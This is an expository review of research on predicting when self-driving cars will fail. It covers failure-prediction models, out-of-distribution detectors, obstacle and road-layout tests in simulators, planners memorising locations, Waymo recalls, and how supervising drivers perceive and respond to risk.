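Even a driver who knew everything about the training data would need some sign that a failure was coming. Researchers have looked for such signs by training software on many recorded failures to predict new ones from camera images. If the software succeeds, the images must contain usable clues, although a person may not be able to pick them out. If it doesn't, the clues may be missing, or the software may not be good enough to find them.

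In an early study, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) divided about 150,000 driving sequences from Switzerland into three equal parts. They used the first part to train a driving model to output a speed and a steering angle from camera images and the car's recent motion. They then ran it on the second part and recorded where it departed from what the human driver had done. They used these records to train a second model to predict whether the driving model would depart from the human driver within the next two seconds. They tested both models on the third part. The parts had to be separate because a model does unusually well on the data it was trained on, which would have hidden its weaknesses.

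The test compared a hypothetical human driver who took over in the scenes that the second model rated most hazardous with one who took over equally often but at regular intervals. With the human driving 25% of the time, choosing the moments by predicted hazard improved the researchers' measure of safety by 19% when a failure meant a deviation of 5 degrees in steering or 2 km/h in speed, and by 154% with looser limits of 10 degrees and 5 km/h. Failures were therefore far from random. They clustered at intersections, in sharp corners, in heavy traffic and among pedestrians.

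Many of these failures were harmless, however. The driving model had no route, so it had no information about which way the human would turn at a junction, and a safe prediction counted as a failure if the human went the other way. Hecker and colleagues also found it "often hard to figure out the underlying reason" why their model rated a scene as hazardous.

Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, a dissertation at the Technical University of Munich, used real interventions instead. During six months of test drives around Munich, BMW's prototypes recorded 2,549 disengagements, in which either the safety driver took over or the system returned control. Kuhn took the ten seconds before each one, added an equal number of uneventful ten-second stretches, and trained software to tell them apart. Guessing would have been right half the time. The accuracy depended on what the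 software received:

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Speed, steering angle, acceleration and turning rate | 78.8% |
| The paths that the car was planning | 79.6% |
| Camera images | 85.1% |
| All three | 89.1% |

Even seven seconds ahead, the combined version predicted over 86% of the disengagements and raised false alarms in under 15% of the uneventful stretches. Rates of 86% and 15% correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.1. At those rates, if one stretch in 1,000 ended in a disengagement, only about one alarm in 175 would precede a disengagement.

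The results are also weaker evidence about failure than they seem. Test drivers may take over when the system has not failed, so the software partly learned to predict when they become uneasy. Because Kuhn drew the uneventful stretches at random, the software could also have done fairly well by recognising busy streets. The method looks for patterns that preceded earlier failures, and these may not appear before a new kind of failure.

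*Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, by Guo and Su (2025), uses three collections of recorded traffic to study two software models that forecast how other road users will move. The forecasting errors fell into two groups, one small and one large. The large-error group ranged from 5.9% of errors, for one model on motorways, to 42.3%, for the other model in city traffic. When a model switched between groups, the number of road users, their average and maximum speeds and the local map hardly changed. Guo and Su conclude that such statistics do not reliably indicate when a model will switch.

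That conclusion is limited, because Guo and Su support it with plots of example scenes and do not report training a predictor on these statistics. A count of road users also leaves out much of what a camera image shows, such as a cyclist looking over her shoulder. And a bad forecast does not always lead to bad driving. Still, their plots suggest that a driver cannot expect to foresee these errors just by noticing how busy or fast the traffic is.

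The findings are easier to reconcile if recognising a risky kind of place and predicting which visit will go wrong are separate abilities. Even in Guo and Su's data, the models switched modes often at city intersections and seldom on motorways. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, September 2026) separates the two abilities more directly. It tests methods for predicting the errors of a planner called VAD. Each method is scored by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

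A planned path counted as one kind of failure if its final heading differed from the human driver's by more than 10 degrees. These failures were rare on straight roads and common in turns, so the navigation command alone, such as to turn or go straight on, was enough to predict them with an AUROC of 0.795. With more information, the score rose above 0.9, but on strongly curved paths alone, every method performed close to chance. A person who always expected trouble in turns could likewise get a good overall score without being able to tell which turns would go wrong.

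### What automatic detectors can settle

An out-of-distribution detector tests whether an input resembles the training data. Some detectors measure how far the input lies from the training examples, and others measure how uncertain the model is about its answer. Developers can also train a detector on labelled examples of unfamiliar inputs. Hodge and colleagues note that such training tends to give better results, but nobody can collect examples of every unfamiliar input in advance.

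Detectors have become good at picking out strange objects. In *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a detector found armchairs, fallen branches, packages and yoga mats in laser scans of alleys and country roads. Unlike two older methods, it did not mark ordinary tree trunks in forests as unfamiliar.

A detector can flag something as unfamiliar without identifying what is wrong. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes tests on small everyday photographs, not driving scenes, in which several detectors reliably separated familiar images from various kinds of unfamiliar ones but gave the different kinds such similar scores that they were hard to tell apart. If driving systems have the same weakness, the score alone may not show whether a car should clean its camera or stop for an unknown animal.

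A detector can also give a normal score when a system's predictions are badly wrong. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) shows how this can happen with models that predict the effects of a machine's own actions. For example, suppose a car is sliding towards the kerb on ice, but its model predicts an ordinary position in the lane because it treats the steering as working normally. A detector that checks this prediction would give a normal score. The paper analyses the general case, in which a model responds too weakly to a change in the controls. The error grows with the size of the change, but the detector's score may hardly move.

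Most importantly for failure prediction, unfamiliarity and failure may have little to do with each other. Advani and colleagues counted it as a failure when VAD's planned path lay on average more than two metres from the human driver's, or led to a collision that the human's path avoided. This happened in 31% of 5,119 test scenes. They then compared several ways of predicting it:

| Information used | AUROC |
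|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity of the front-camera image | 0.500 |
| Unfamiliarity of the system's bird's-eye view of the scene | 0.526 |
| The car's motion and the navigation command | 0.753 |
| The planner's internal representation | 0.844 |
| The car's motion, the command and the planned path | 0.900 |

The unfamiliarity of a scene was practically useless for predicting when the planner would fail, although in a separate test with map-drawing software it gave some indication of errors, with scores of up to 0.729. The poor result may be partly because the test scenes came from the same cities as the training scenes, so few were truly new. The result shows that a planner can fail often for reasons unrelated to novelty, but it does not show that new situations are harmless.

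The strong result in the last row is partly built in, because a planned path necessarily contains some information about its own distance from the human's path. When Advani and colleagues tried to predict which plans would pass within a metre of another road user, the same information gave a score of only 0.703. Still, much of the helpful information came from outside the planner's internal workings. Someone in the car can feel its speed and may see its planned path on a screen, so watching what the car is about to do could be more useful than judging how strange the street looks. The study did not test whether people can use that information as well as the software did.

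Other researchers train a monitor directly on failures, without measuring novelty. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) did this for three planners in a simulator in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Their monitor uses a planner's internal representations of other road users, the car itself and the road to estimate whether the car will collide, miss a red light or stop sign, or leave its route within two seconds. Its AUROC was between 0.833 and 0.868 on the test routes, and between 0.807 and 0.923 on another set of new routes.

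When set to raise false alarms in at most 5% of failure-free moments, the monitor caught 50% to 73% of failures. These percentages overstate how well the monitor works, because a single alarm at any time in the last two seconds counted as a catch. On one planner, a competing monitor that did no better than guessing (AUROC 0.496) still caught 32%. Liang and colleagues did not compare their monitor with software trained on the car's motion and planned path, the combination that did best for Advani and colleagues. It is therefore unclear how much the internal representations add.

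A monitor of this kind might let the car slow down by itself when the risk rises. It would be much less useful as an alarm for a supervising driver, because it could sound falsely for up to three seconds in every uneventful minute, and a correct alarm would give the driver about one and a half seconds to act.

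## Obstacles on the road

If the strangeness of a scene is a poor guide to failure, a driver needs to know more about how failures happen. Whether the car will stop for an obstacle, meaning an object or creature in or near its path, or steer around it depends on several steps inside the system, each of which can go wrong in its own way.

### How an obstacle can defeat a system

The perception software may miss an obstacle even when the sensors have recorded it clearly. A laser scan may contain a dense cluster of points where a hay bale lies, but if the software doesn't classify the cluster as an object, the planner's input shows an empty lane.

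In other cases, the perception system detects the obstacle but the planner drives on. In April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi entered floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed. Anyone watching it slow down would have had good reason to expect it to stop. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, while it worked on a permanent fix, restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads.

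A planner may also have learned to respond to a certain kind of object with a fixed manoeuvre. If it has learned to change lanes at traffic cones, it may do so for cones on the verge, but fail to do so when something else blocks the lane. Other harmless things, such as a picture of a child on a bus shelter, may make a car brake or swerve, risking a collision with the car behind or traffic in the next lane.

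It can be hard to tell from outside whether a car failed to detect an obstacle or detected it and responded badly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions of Waymo cars with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo attributes the collisions to how its software detected the barriers or responded to them, but does not say how many had each cause. A supervising driver has even less information, because the planner can mishandle an obstacle that appears on the dashboard screen, as apparently happened with Slotkin's dumpster.

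### The same road with a different obstacle

To find out whether an unfamiliar obstacle causes a failure, researchers need to know how the car would have driven past a familiar one in the same place. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) makes this comparison in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, with 100 pairs of routes that average about 220 metres. One route in each pair uses only standard CARLA situations, which the models were trained on. The other has the same road and traffic with one deliberate change, such as a pig crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. There are 17 types of change.

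Seven trained driving models drove the routes, three times each. TCP and SimLingo use a single front camera, while UniAD, HiP-AD and Orion use six. SimLingo and Orion also build on language models. TransFuser++ combines cameras with lidar. PlanT 2.0 needs no sensors, because the simulator gives it the exact positions of objects. All seven completed fewer of the altered routes correctly:

| Model | Success on familiar routes | Success on altered routes | Relative drop |
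|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |

The relative drops average 22.8%. PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo, the two models with the best record on familiar routes, had the largest drops, so anyone who judged them by that record would have been too optimistic. Almost all the altered routes could be completed, since a hand-written program with access to exact positions, which the researchers had extended to cover the new situations, completed 95.3% of them.

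The type of change made a great difference. For the four models that did well on familiar routes (HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0), Gerstenecker and colleagues compared a combined score, the harmonic mean of the success rate and a driving score that falls with each infraction. The average drops were:

| What the altered route demands | Example | Drop in combined score |
|---|---|---|
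| Ignoring something harmless | Roadworks in the opposite lane | about 4% |
| Braking for a changed cause | An animal instead of a pedestrian | 7.2% |
| Steering around a changed obstacle | A parked car at an odd angle | 33.6% |
| Doing something rarely or never shown in training | Waiting at a fully blocked road | 53.6% |

The models were worst at steering around obstacles made from unusual objects, scoring between 11 and 23 out of 100. In one such case, the obstacle stood out in TransFuser++'s lidar data, but the software did not mark it as an object. But missed detections can't be the whole explanation, because PlanT 2.0 did not have to detect anything and still scored only 11.7.

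Perception errors could also be harmless. When a car was parked at an odd angle, TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often detected it as being in the standard position from their training data, but TransFuser++ sometimes got past it. A passenger who saw the wrong angle on a screen might have wrongly predicted a crash.

The systems did much better at braking for animals, but their success depended on the animal's shape. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles, a difference few drivers would guess. HiP-AD tended to classify an animal as a pedestrian if it had long, clearly visible legs, and it placed the detection box around the legs.

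When trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, the right response was to wait 60 seconds until the simulator removed them. In one run, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to continue at full speed. TransFuser++'s combined score fell by 26.7% in these situations, and PlanT 2.0's fell by 69.5%.

The hardest test was a large wall across the road. In four out of five cases, the wall had a full-size photograph of a road on it. All four models' scores fell from about 100 to zero. SimLingo planned a path along the road in the photograph and correctly identified a car in the photograph. TransFuser++ did not stop either, although it uses lidar, which measures the distance to a wall regardless of what is printed on it.

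For walls and blocked roads, the paired "familiar" routes had no obstacle at all, so the drop in scores measures the effect of adding an obstacle to an ordinary drive. It is only weak evidence of how unfamiliar obstacles compare with familiar ones. The training situations also included only obstacles that a car could get past, so the models had no example of waiting for one to go away. The 33.6% drop better measures the effect of an unfamiliar obstacle, because most of those routes replaced one obstacle with another.

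A low score does not always mean dangerous driving, either. With snow or stickers on the stop signs, SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of cases, but it had usually recognised the sign and stopped too far before the line. A run with a collision can also score higher than one without. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026), another simulator study, gradually narrowed the gap between two parked cars. In one run with the gap fully closed, the model TFv6 stopped and scored 39.1, while the model BridgeDrive pushed past the cars, touching them, and scored 54.5. Anyone asking people to predict failures therefore has to specify whether stopping, touching the cars or both count as failure.

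### The planner that looked for cones

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, had already examined why such failures happen. The PlanT 2.0 planner receives a simple map of the road and a list of objects with their types, positions, sizes and speeds. The researchers could therefore move or delete one object and see how the planned path changed. Because the list is accurate, any failure comes from the planning. The planner had learned to imitate a rule-based driving program from about 500,000 recorded moments of its driving.

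The standard roadworks in CARLA consist of a large warning sign with cones behind it. When the researchers removed the cones and left the sign standing in the lane, the planner did not steer around it. When they moved the whole site to the opposite lane, or to the right of the car's lane, the planner still planned to swerve. Whether it swerved depended on the presence of cones, and hardly at all on whether anything blocked the way.

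The *Fail2Drive* tests confirmed this in complete drives. Without the cones, PlanT 2.0's score at roadworks fell from 100 to zero. The system also made a wide detour around a single mailbox on the centre line, roughly where a cone would have stood. TransFuser++ depended on the warning sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to zero when the researchers removed the sign. A driver who had learned one system's weakness would have made the wrong prediction about the other.

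Whether PlanT 2.0 got around an obstacle also depended on how close the car was. From a moderate distance, it planned a good path around the roadworks. When the researchers placed the car closer, it did not make the lane change steep enough, and its planned path ran into the obstacle. PlanT 2.0 had learned by imitating a program that always changed lanes in much the same way.

The car's angle also affected its planned speed. In the training data, the program had pulled out to overtake only when the oncoming lane was clear, so a car already turned towards that lane always had a free road ahead. When the researchers turned PlanT 2.0's car by 10 to 15 degrees with traffic coming the other way, its planned speed jumped to that of normal driving. In another test, where a parked car pulled out, the planned speed fell as the distance shrank but went back up to 36 km/h at less than six metres, probably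 because the training data contained no encounter that late. Whether a system can handle roadworks therefore depends on details such as the car's angle, even when the cones are the same.

Human drivers respond strongly to where an obstacle is. In *Which parts of the road guide obstacle avoidance?* (Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink, 2020), eight people drove a simulator at a fixed 90 km/h while a low block appeared ahead in one of 77 positions. In 70 of these positions, the car would have missed the block by going straight on, but all eight drivers still responded to some blocks outside the car's width. People therefore also swerve modestly around harmless objects, and someone who sees a self-driving car do the same may not realise that it would have swerved just as much for a cone on the far side of the road. The block was always the same, so the experiment can't show how much people's steering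 depends on the type of obstacle.

### How much carries over to real cars

These experiments confirm that a planner trained by imitation can drive well on familiar routes while relying on cues that merely accompany an obstacle, a known weakness of this kind of training. The evidence about the cause is unusually good because each altered route has a matching familiar one.

These results do not show how often cars in service fail. The researchers chose the situations because they were hard, and they tested no commercial system. The models had also been trained on a narrow set of simulated obstacles, with one standard type of roadworks, whereas a company with a large fleet has recordings of many more. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to the CARLA simulator, but argue that a system has to be robust there before it can be robust on real roads. Even that seems too strong, because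 a system trained on real camera images might fail in CARLA only because the graphics differ from those images, and still cope with a real hay bale.

Simulator results also go out of date quickly. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) gave SimLingo further training in which an expert program took over shortly before a collision became unavoidable and demonstrated a way out. This raised SimLingo's success rate on the altered *Fail2Drive* routes from 55% to 66%, although the training did not use those routes.

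*AutoAgent0* (October 2026) adds a separate checker, with its own object detection, to an unchanged planner. The checker tests each planned path against fixed rules. If it rejects them all, a general-purpose vision-language model chooses another manoeuvre, such as braking, going around or reversing, and the checker tests that too. One planner's success on the altered routes rose from 75.0% to 85.3%, and the car stopped at the wall with the photograph of a road. Across the planners tested, collisions with pedestrians and animals almost disappeared. In some cases the car stopped instead of colliding because the system found no acceptable way to continue. A driver who had learned to expect a crash at such obstacles would now have to expect the car to get stuck instead.

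### What looks risky to a driver

To predict when a self-driving system will fail to handle an obstacle, a person has to pick out the scenes that are difficult for the system. Scenes that feel dangerous are an obvious candidate, so it helps to know what makes a scene feel dangerous. de Winter, Hoogmoed and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting perceived risk of traffic scenes using computer vision*, showed 210 dashcam photographs from around Karlsruhe, Germany, to 1,378 people from many countries. Each person saw 100 of them and answered the question "As a driver, how risky would you judge this situation?" on a scale from no risk to extreme risk.

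Individual ratings varied widely, but the averages were very stable. When the researchers split the raters into two halves, the average ratings from the two halves correlated at 0.98. They then used standard object-recognition software to count the people in each photograph and to measure how large the road users appeared. On a scale from 0 to 100, the best-fitting formula was

perceived risk = 26.5 + 2.61 × (number of people) + 0.09 × (average apparent size),

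where the apparent size is the square root of the area, in pixels, of the box that the software draws around a road user. An empty road scores 26.5. Three pedestrians with an average size of 100 pixels bring the score to about 43. The formula's predictions correlated with the average ratings at r = 0.62, which means that these two simple measurements account for about 38% of the variation between photographs. The formula came closer to the average rating than about 85% of the individual raters did.

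Adding the car's speed raised the correlation to 0.75. Raters, who couldn't see the speed, judged scenes to be safer when the car was going faster, probably because people drive fast where the road is open and slow down where it is not. The photograph with the lowest risk rating showed a completely straight, empty road, and the one with the highest showed an oncoming car.

Perceived risk of this kind differs from the likelihood that a machine will fail. Risk to a driver depends on how probable a crash is and how bad it would be, and much of it comes from what other people might do, whereas a machine's failure depends on whether its software can deal with the scene. A pedestrian crossing in daylight is a serious risk, since a mistake could kill someone, but the planner may have learned from thousands of such crossings. A chain across an entrance is neither a person nor a vehicle, so the formula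 gives it the same score as an empty road, yet chains and gates were the subject of Waymo's 2025 recall. Human raters might notice the chain, though. The formula captures only part of what people respond to, and it badly underestimated the perceived risk of one scene with a railway crossing.

How risky a scene feels is partly related to how likely the system is to fail. In the Swiss driving data that Hecker and colleagues analysed, failures clustered in heavy traffic and among pedestrians. It also makes sense to watch the car most closely where a mistake would do the most harm, even if a mistake is unlikely. But a driver may wrongly assume that the system can handle a scene because it feels safe. The study of perceived risk cannot show how often people do this, because participants answered questions about risk as a driver, with no mention of automation.

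### Minor accidents caught on video

Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025) studied machine failure more directly in *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*. They searched YouTube, Twitter and three Chinese video sites for recordings drivers had made inside their own cars, and selected 277 clips of "micro accidents", such as sudden braking, swerving within the lane or taking a wrong turn. The paper describes the systems as Level 3, but the drivers were supposed to supervise, which makes the systems Level 2 by the usual standard.

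Obstacle cases, mainly emergency braking after the system failed to recognise something, made up 55 of the clips (20%). Another 118 clips showed bad lane changes or wrong turns, 85 showed unsteady lane keeping and 19 showed traffic violations. People upload what they find striking, and may prefer clips in which the car is at fault, so these counts do not measure how common each problem is on the road.

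Xiang and colleagues also found that obstacle cases were more likely in dense traffic and when the car's display showed that it had misidentified a person, vehicle, object or sign. The type of road made little difference. The systems handled some stationary obstacles well, but not ones that appeared suddenly, which are also hard for people.

The driver's role also varied. When an obstacle appeared, the car usually slowed or braked by itself, though not always sensibly. When it drifted in its lane, it often sounded a warning, and the driver had to steady it. During bad lane changes, it typically didn't correct itself, and the driver had to step in. The videos seldom show the drivers' faces, so they provide little evidence of what the drivers expected.

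To study expectations, the researchers stopped 40 of the clips 0.4 seconds before the incident and showed them to online viewers with driving licences. Each viewer watched one clip, rated it on several scales from 1 to 7, and described any emergency that might be about to happen. Viewers expected an emergency in only 61 of 189 responses (32%).

The true share may be lower. Viewers who expected nothing had to describe the weather and the road instead, and the researchers discarded responses that got these wrong. That check could remove only people who had not predicted an incident. It is also unclear how many of the 61 named the incident that followed. Because every clip led to an incident, the study has no false-alarm rate, so it is unknown how well viewers could distinguish dangerous situations from safe ones. The paper's summary refers to two-thirds of "drivers" failing to recognise the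 danger, but these were people watching half a minute of video at home. The drivers in the cars may have done better, since they knew the car and could feel it move, or worse, if a long, uneventful trip had made them less attentive.

The viewers' overall risk ratings depended much more on how bad they thought an emergency would be than on how likely they thought it was, with standardised weights of 0.77 and 0.30. Someone who judges this way will pay little attention to a likely but minor failure, such as a needless stop.

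Viewers also made little use of misidentified objects on the car's display as a clue about obstacles, although misidentified objects were among the circumstances most closely linked to the obstacle cases. They rated an emergency as more likely when the display showed that the car had misread the lane markings (4.78) than when it showed no errors (3.94). When it showed that the car had misidentified an object, the rating was 4.03, almost the same as with no errors.

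## Unusual road layouts

A self-driving system can also fail when nothing is in its way, because it can misjudge where the road goes or which path to take along it. This can happen where the road bends oddly, crosses another road at an unmarked intersection, leads into a roundabout, climbs a steep hill or runs through temporary lanes.

### Paths learned at similar places

Most recorded driving is straight or gently curved, so very tight turns have little influence on a planner trained by imitation. The planner may therefore steer too little on such turns. Where markings are missing, it may pick a path that suits a different kind of junction.

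In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) introduced CARNOVEL, a set of simulator tests, including abnormal turns, hills and roundabouts, for driving models trained in a single simulated town. They found that the leading planners of the time tended to fail unpredictably in these scenes.

Their remedy was to train several planners on the same recordings. The planners tend to agree about scenes that resemble the recordings and to disagree about unfamiliar ones, so disagreement can serve as a warning. For a possible path y in a scene x, planner k estimates how likely a human expert would be to drive it, written q_k(y | x). The system then chooses the path

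y* = arg max_y min_k log q_k(y | x),

which is the path whose lowest rating is highest. Suppose that at a roundabout one planner strongly favours driving straight across the middle and the others rate this as very unlikely, while all of them find it fairly likely that an expert would follow the curve. The rule chooses the curve.

This method outperformed the older planners on CARNOVEL, but it handled only some of the unfamiliar scenes. Its weakness is that planners trained on the same recordings can all make the same mistake. *Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Francis, Chen and colleagues, 2022) later reported better results on the same tests with a modular system that, among other changes, fitted its candidate paths to the shape of the road.

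### Paths learned at the same place

A planner may also drive a road well because its training included that road. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) shows how much a planner can rely on knowledge of a place. The experiment replaced a planner's camera input with stored data from up to ten earlier drives past the same spot. The planner still received its speed, its acceleration and a navigation command, but no information about the current traffic.

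The planner was tested on NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark made from recorded drives. In the benchmark's original version, the planner looks at each scene once and plans the next four seconds. Leaving the road or causing a collision can reduce the score to zero. Otherwise, the score depends on progress, comfort and safety margins. The planner scored 91.1 out of 100 with memories alone, 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither.

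A planner can evidently get a very good NAVSIM score without seeing the road in front of it, although nobody could drive safely this way. The test is short, which makes a good score easier to get, because a car that is already braking for a red light usually just has to keep braking. On longer routes in the CARLA simulator, which start from a standstill, the planner completed only 9.5% of routes with memories, against 30.5% with cameras.

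Ordinary planners have no such store of memories, but they may memorise places during training. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) point out that 89.6% of NAVSIM's test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. They published a new split of the data that uses separate areas of each city (Boston, Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore) for training and testing. They trained one version of each planner on the standard split and one on the new split, then compared the two on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The standard version had often trained on other drives past the same places, but the other version never had.

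| Planner | Score, standard training | Score, places held out | Change | Scenes scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive (cameras and lidar) | 87.45 | 81.39 | −6.1 | 5.4% → 10.6% |
| Latent TransFuser (cameras) | 81.02 | 77.19 | −3.8 | 12.1% → 15.1% |
| DrivoR (cameras) | 93.16 | 89.72 | −3.4 | 2.7% → 5.5% |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.34 | 62.82 | −1.5 | 28.4% → 30.1% |

Ego-MLP cannot recognise places, so its loss of 1.5 points is a rough estimate of how much the change of training data matters for reasons other than place recognition. The other planners lost more, mainly through outright failures. The share of scenes scoring zero about doubled for DiffusionDrive and DrivoR, while the average score in the remaining scenes fell by at most 1.4 points. Almost half of DiffusionDrive's loss came from plans that left the road by half a metre or more.

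The losses were also concentrated where memory could have helped. DiffusionDrive's standard version led by 6.9 points at places that a standard training drive had passed in the same direction, but by only 0.7 everywhere else, which is within the margin of error. The standard training had therefore improved its driving on particular roads rather than in general.

Individual scenes show what the planners had memorised. One is a wide intersection in Boston without lane markings. All drives through it in the standard training set took the same path, and the standard versions of DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser both followed this path, although nothing in the camera images marked it. When trained without data from that place, Latent TransFuser planned a right turn that left the road and scored zero. DiffusionDrive drifted left but scored 84, compared with 90 for its standard version.

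Another scene is a hotel driveway in Las Vegas that requires a tight left turn, a manoeuvre that is rare in the training data. The standard versions turned sharply enough, but the versions that had never trained there both turned too little. Latent TransFuser's plan ran into a parked car, while DiffusionDrive's cut the curve, hit nothing and got full marks. Someone who correctly predicted that the car would turn too little could still have been wrong about whether it would fail.

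Layouts that look ordinary can also cause failures. On a narrow road in Pittsburgh with a slight left bend, the versions that had not been trained at that location planned a path only a few decimetres further to the left, which was enough to leave the road and score zero.

DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser also draw a map of their surroundings, and about 65% of the mapped area is hidden from the sensors. The standard version of DiffusionDrive mapped hidden road almost as accurately as visible road, with overlap scores of 0.654 for hidden road and 0.659 for visible road, where 1 is a perfect match. Without training at the test locations, the scores were 0.480 and 0.538. A driver shown such a map on the dashboard might see a convincing picture of a junction that the car had not yet detected, and conclude that the car was ready for it.

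Löwens and colleagues concluded that memorised places were unlikely to be the main reason for good scores. When they removed all Pittsburgh scenes from DrivoR's training and tested it in Pittsburgh on a newer version of NAVSIM, its score rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7. Removing two simulated towns from its CARLA training did not hurt its performance either. However, when Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training of DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser, both lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities.

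The results may disagree because the newer NAVSIM includes computer-generated views from positions beside the recorded path, where a memorised path might be less useful. Poh and colleagues did not test this. The two teams also tested different planners in this experiment, but that probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because DrivoR also lost points under the new division of the data. The case for memorisation is strong for recorded scenes but unsettled for others.

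These scores are not crash rates. A car on the road replans many times a second and may correct a bad plan, and commercial systems have far more training data than these research planners. But if commercial planners also memorise places, a good record on streets that a fleet drives every day will overstate how well its cars would do on unfamiliar streets.

### Bending the road in recorded scenes

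Researchers can also keep the scene and change the road. *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this to test trajectory predictors, the component of a self-driving system that forecasts where other vehicles will go. The test did not involve a complete car. A predictor uses a detailed map and five seconds of recorded movement to forecast the next six seconds.

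The team took 100 recorded scenes and bent the road in three ways, each at 18 settings of varying strength, using a method that Bahari and colleagues had published in 2022. The altered roads were meant to be realistic, and a vehicle could physically have followed them. The team then compared an existing predictor, HPTR, with their own version of it, which also receives the boundaries of the road:

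| Road | HPTR: trajectories off the road at some point | HPTR: single time steps off the road | With road boundaries: trajectories off the road at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.5% | 0.35% | 0.17% |
| Smooth turn | 29.5% | 9.93% | 0% |
| Double turn | 51.5% | 17.37% | 1.0% |
| Ripples | 61.0% | 25.04% | 0.34% |
| All alterations | 66.0% | 26.18% | 1.0% |

The 66% figure counts every trajectory with at least one point off the road. HPTR's predictions were off the road at 26% of time steps. The 66% is also higher than the figure for any of the three kinds of bend, so it cannot be their average. It probably reflects the worst result for each scene, in which case it does not mean that the predictor would fail on two in three unusual bends.

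Even so, the rise from 1.5% is striking, because HPTR did not have to detect the bend, which was included in the map it received. The model had apparently learned how vehicles usually move, but not that they stay on the road.

The improved version rules out most of these errors by construction. For each direction in which a vehicle may legally drive, it takes the left and right edges of the road from the map. The network then chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 for each pair of opposite edge points l and r, which gives the path

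p = w·l + (1 − w)·r.

Every such point lies between the edges, however oddly the road bends. The remaining 1% came from small errors in smoothing the edges. On ordinary scenes, the new version was slightly less accurate than HPTR by most measures. The new version also depends entirely on the map, so if roadworks have moved the lanes and the map still shows the old ones, the path will stay between the old edges.

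### A road that has changed

Temporary layouts can also cause commercial systems to fail. Waymo issued a recall in June 2026 because its cars had entered closed sections of motorway. According to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026), the recall filed with NHTSA covers 3,871 vehicles and lists at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. The incidents began in early April, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). The cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo had already restricted motorway driving in May, and it changed the software to keep the cars out of such zones.

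These accounts do not explain why the cars missed the signs, so it is unclear whether the cars were following a stored map of the open road. Either way, a passenger would have found the failure hard to predict. Someone who had ridden safely along the motorway the week before the work began had good reason to expect another safe trip. The closure signs were the best clue, but a passenger who noticed them would probably have assumed that the car had detected them too.

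### Why a slow drift gives little warning

When a system misjudges a bend, the supervising driver may first notice that the car is no longer in the middle of its lane, and how soon depends on how fast the car is drifting. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues studied this in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020), using 20 people in a simulator at the University of Leeds. An automated car drove around a bend at 8 metres per second (about 18 mph). After a few seconds, its rate of turning became slightly wrong and stayed wrong, and no alarm sounded. The drivers had to keep the car on the road, and took over by pulling a lever behind the steering wheel.

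The researchers described each failure by T, the time the car would take to leave the road if nobody intervened. On average, drivers took over when the time they had left was

0.33 + 0.36 × T seconds.

Their response time was the rest, 0.64 × T − 0.33 seconds. For three of the failures, this gives:

| Time until the car leaves the road | Average response time | Time left at takeover |
|---|---|---|
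| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s |
| 7.1 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s |

For each extra second available, drivers waited about 0.64 seconds longer before reacting, which left them about 0.36 seconds of extra margin. They therefore reacted later to a mild failure but were still safer.

Simple geometry helps to explain the wait. If a car moving at speed v turns at a rate that is wrong by a small constant amount ω, it is off course after t seconds by roughly

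d = ½ × v × ω × t².

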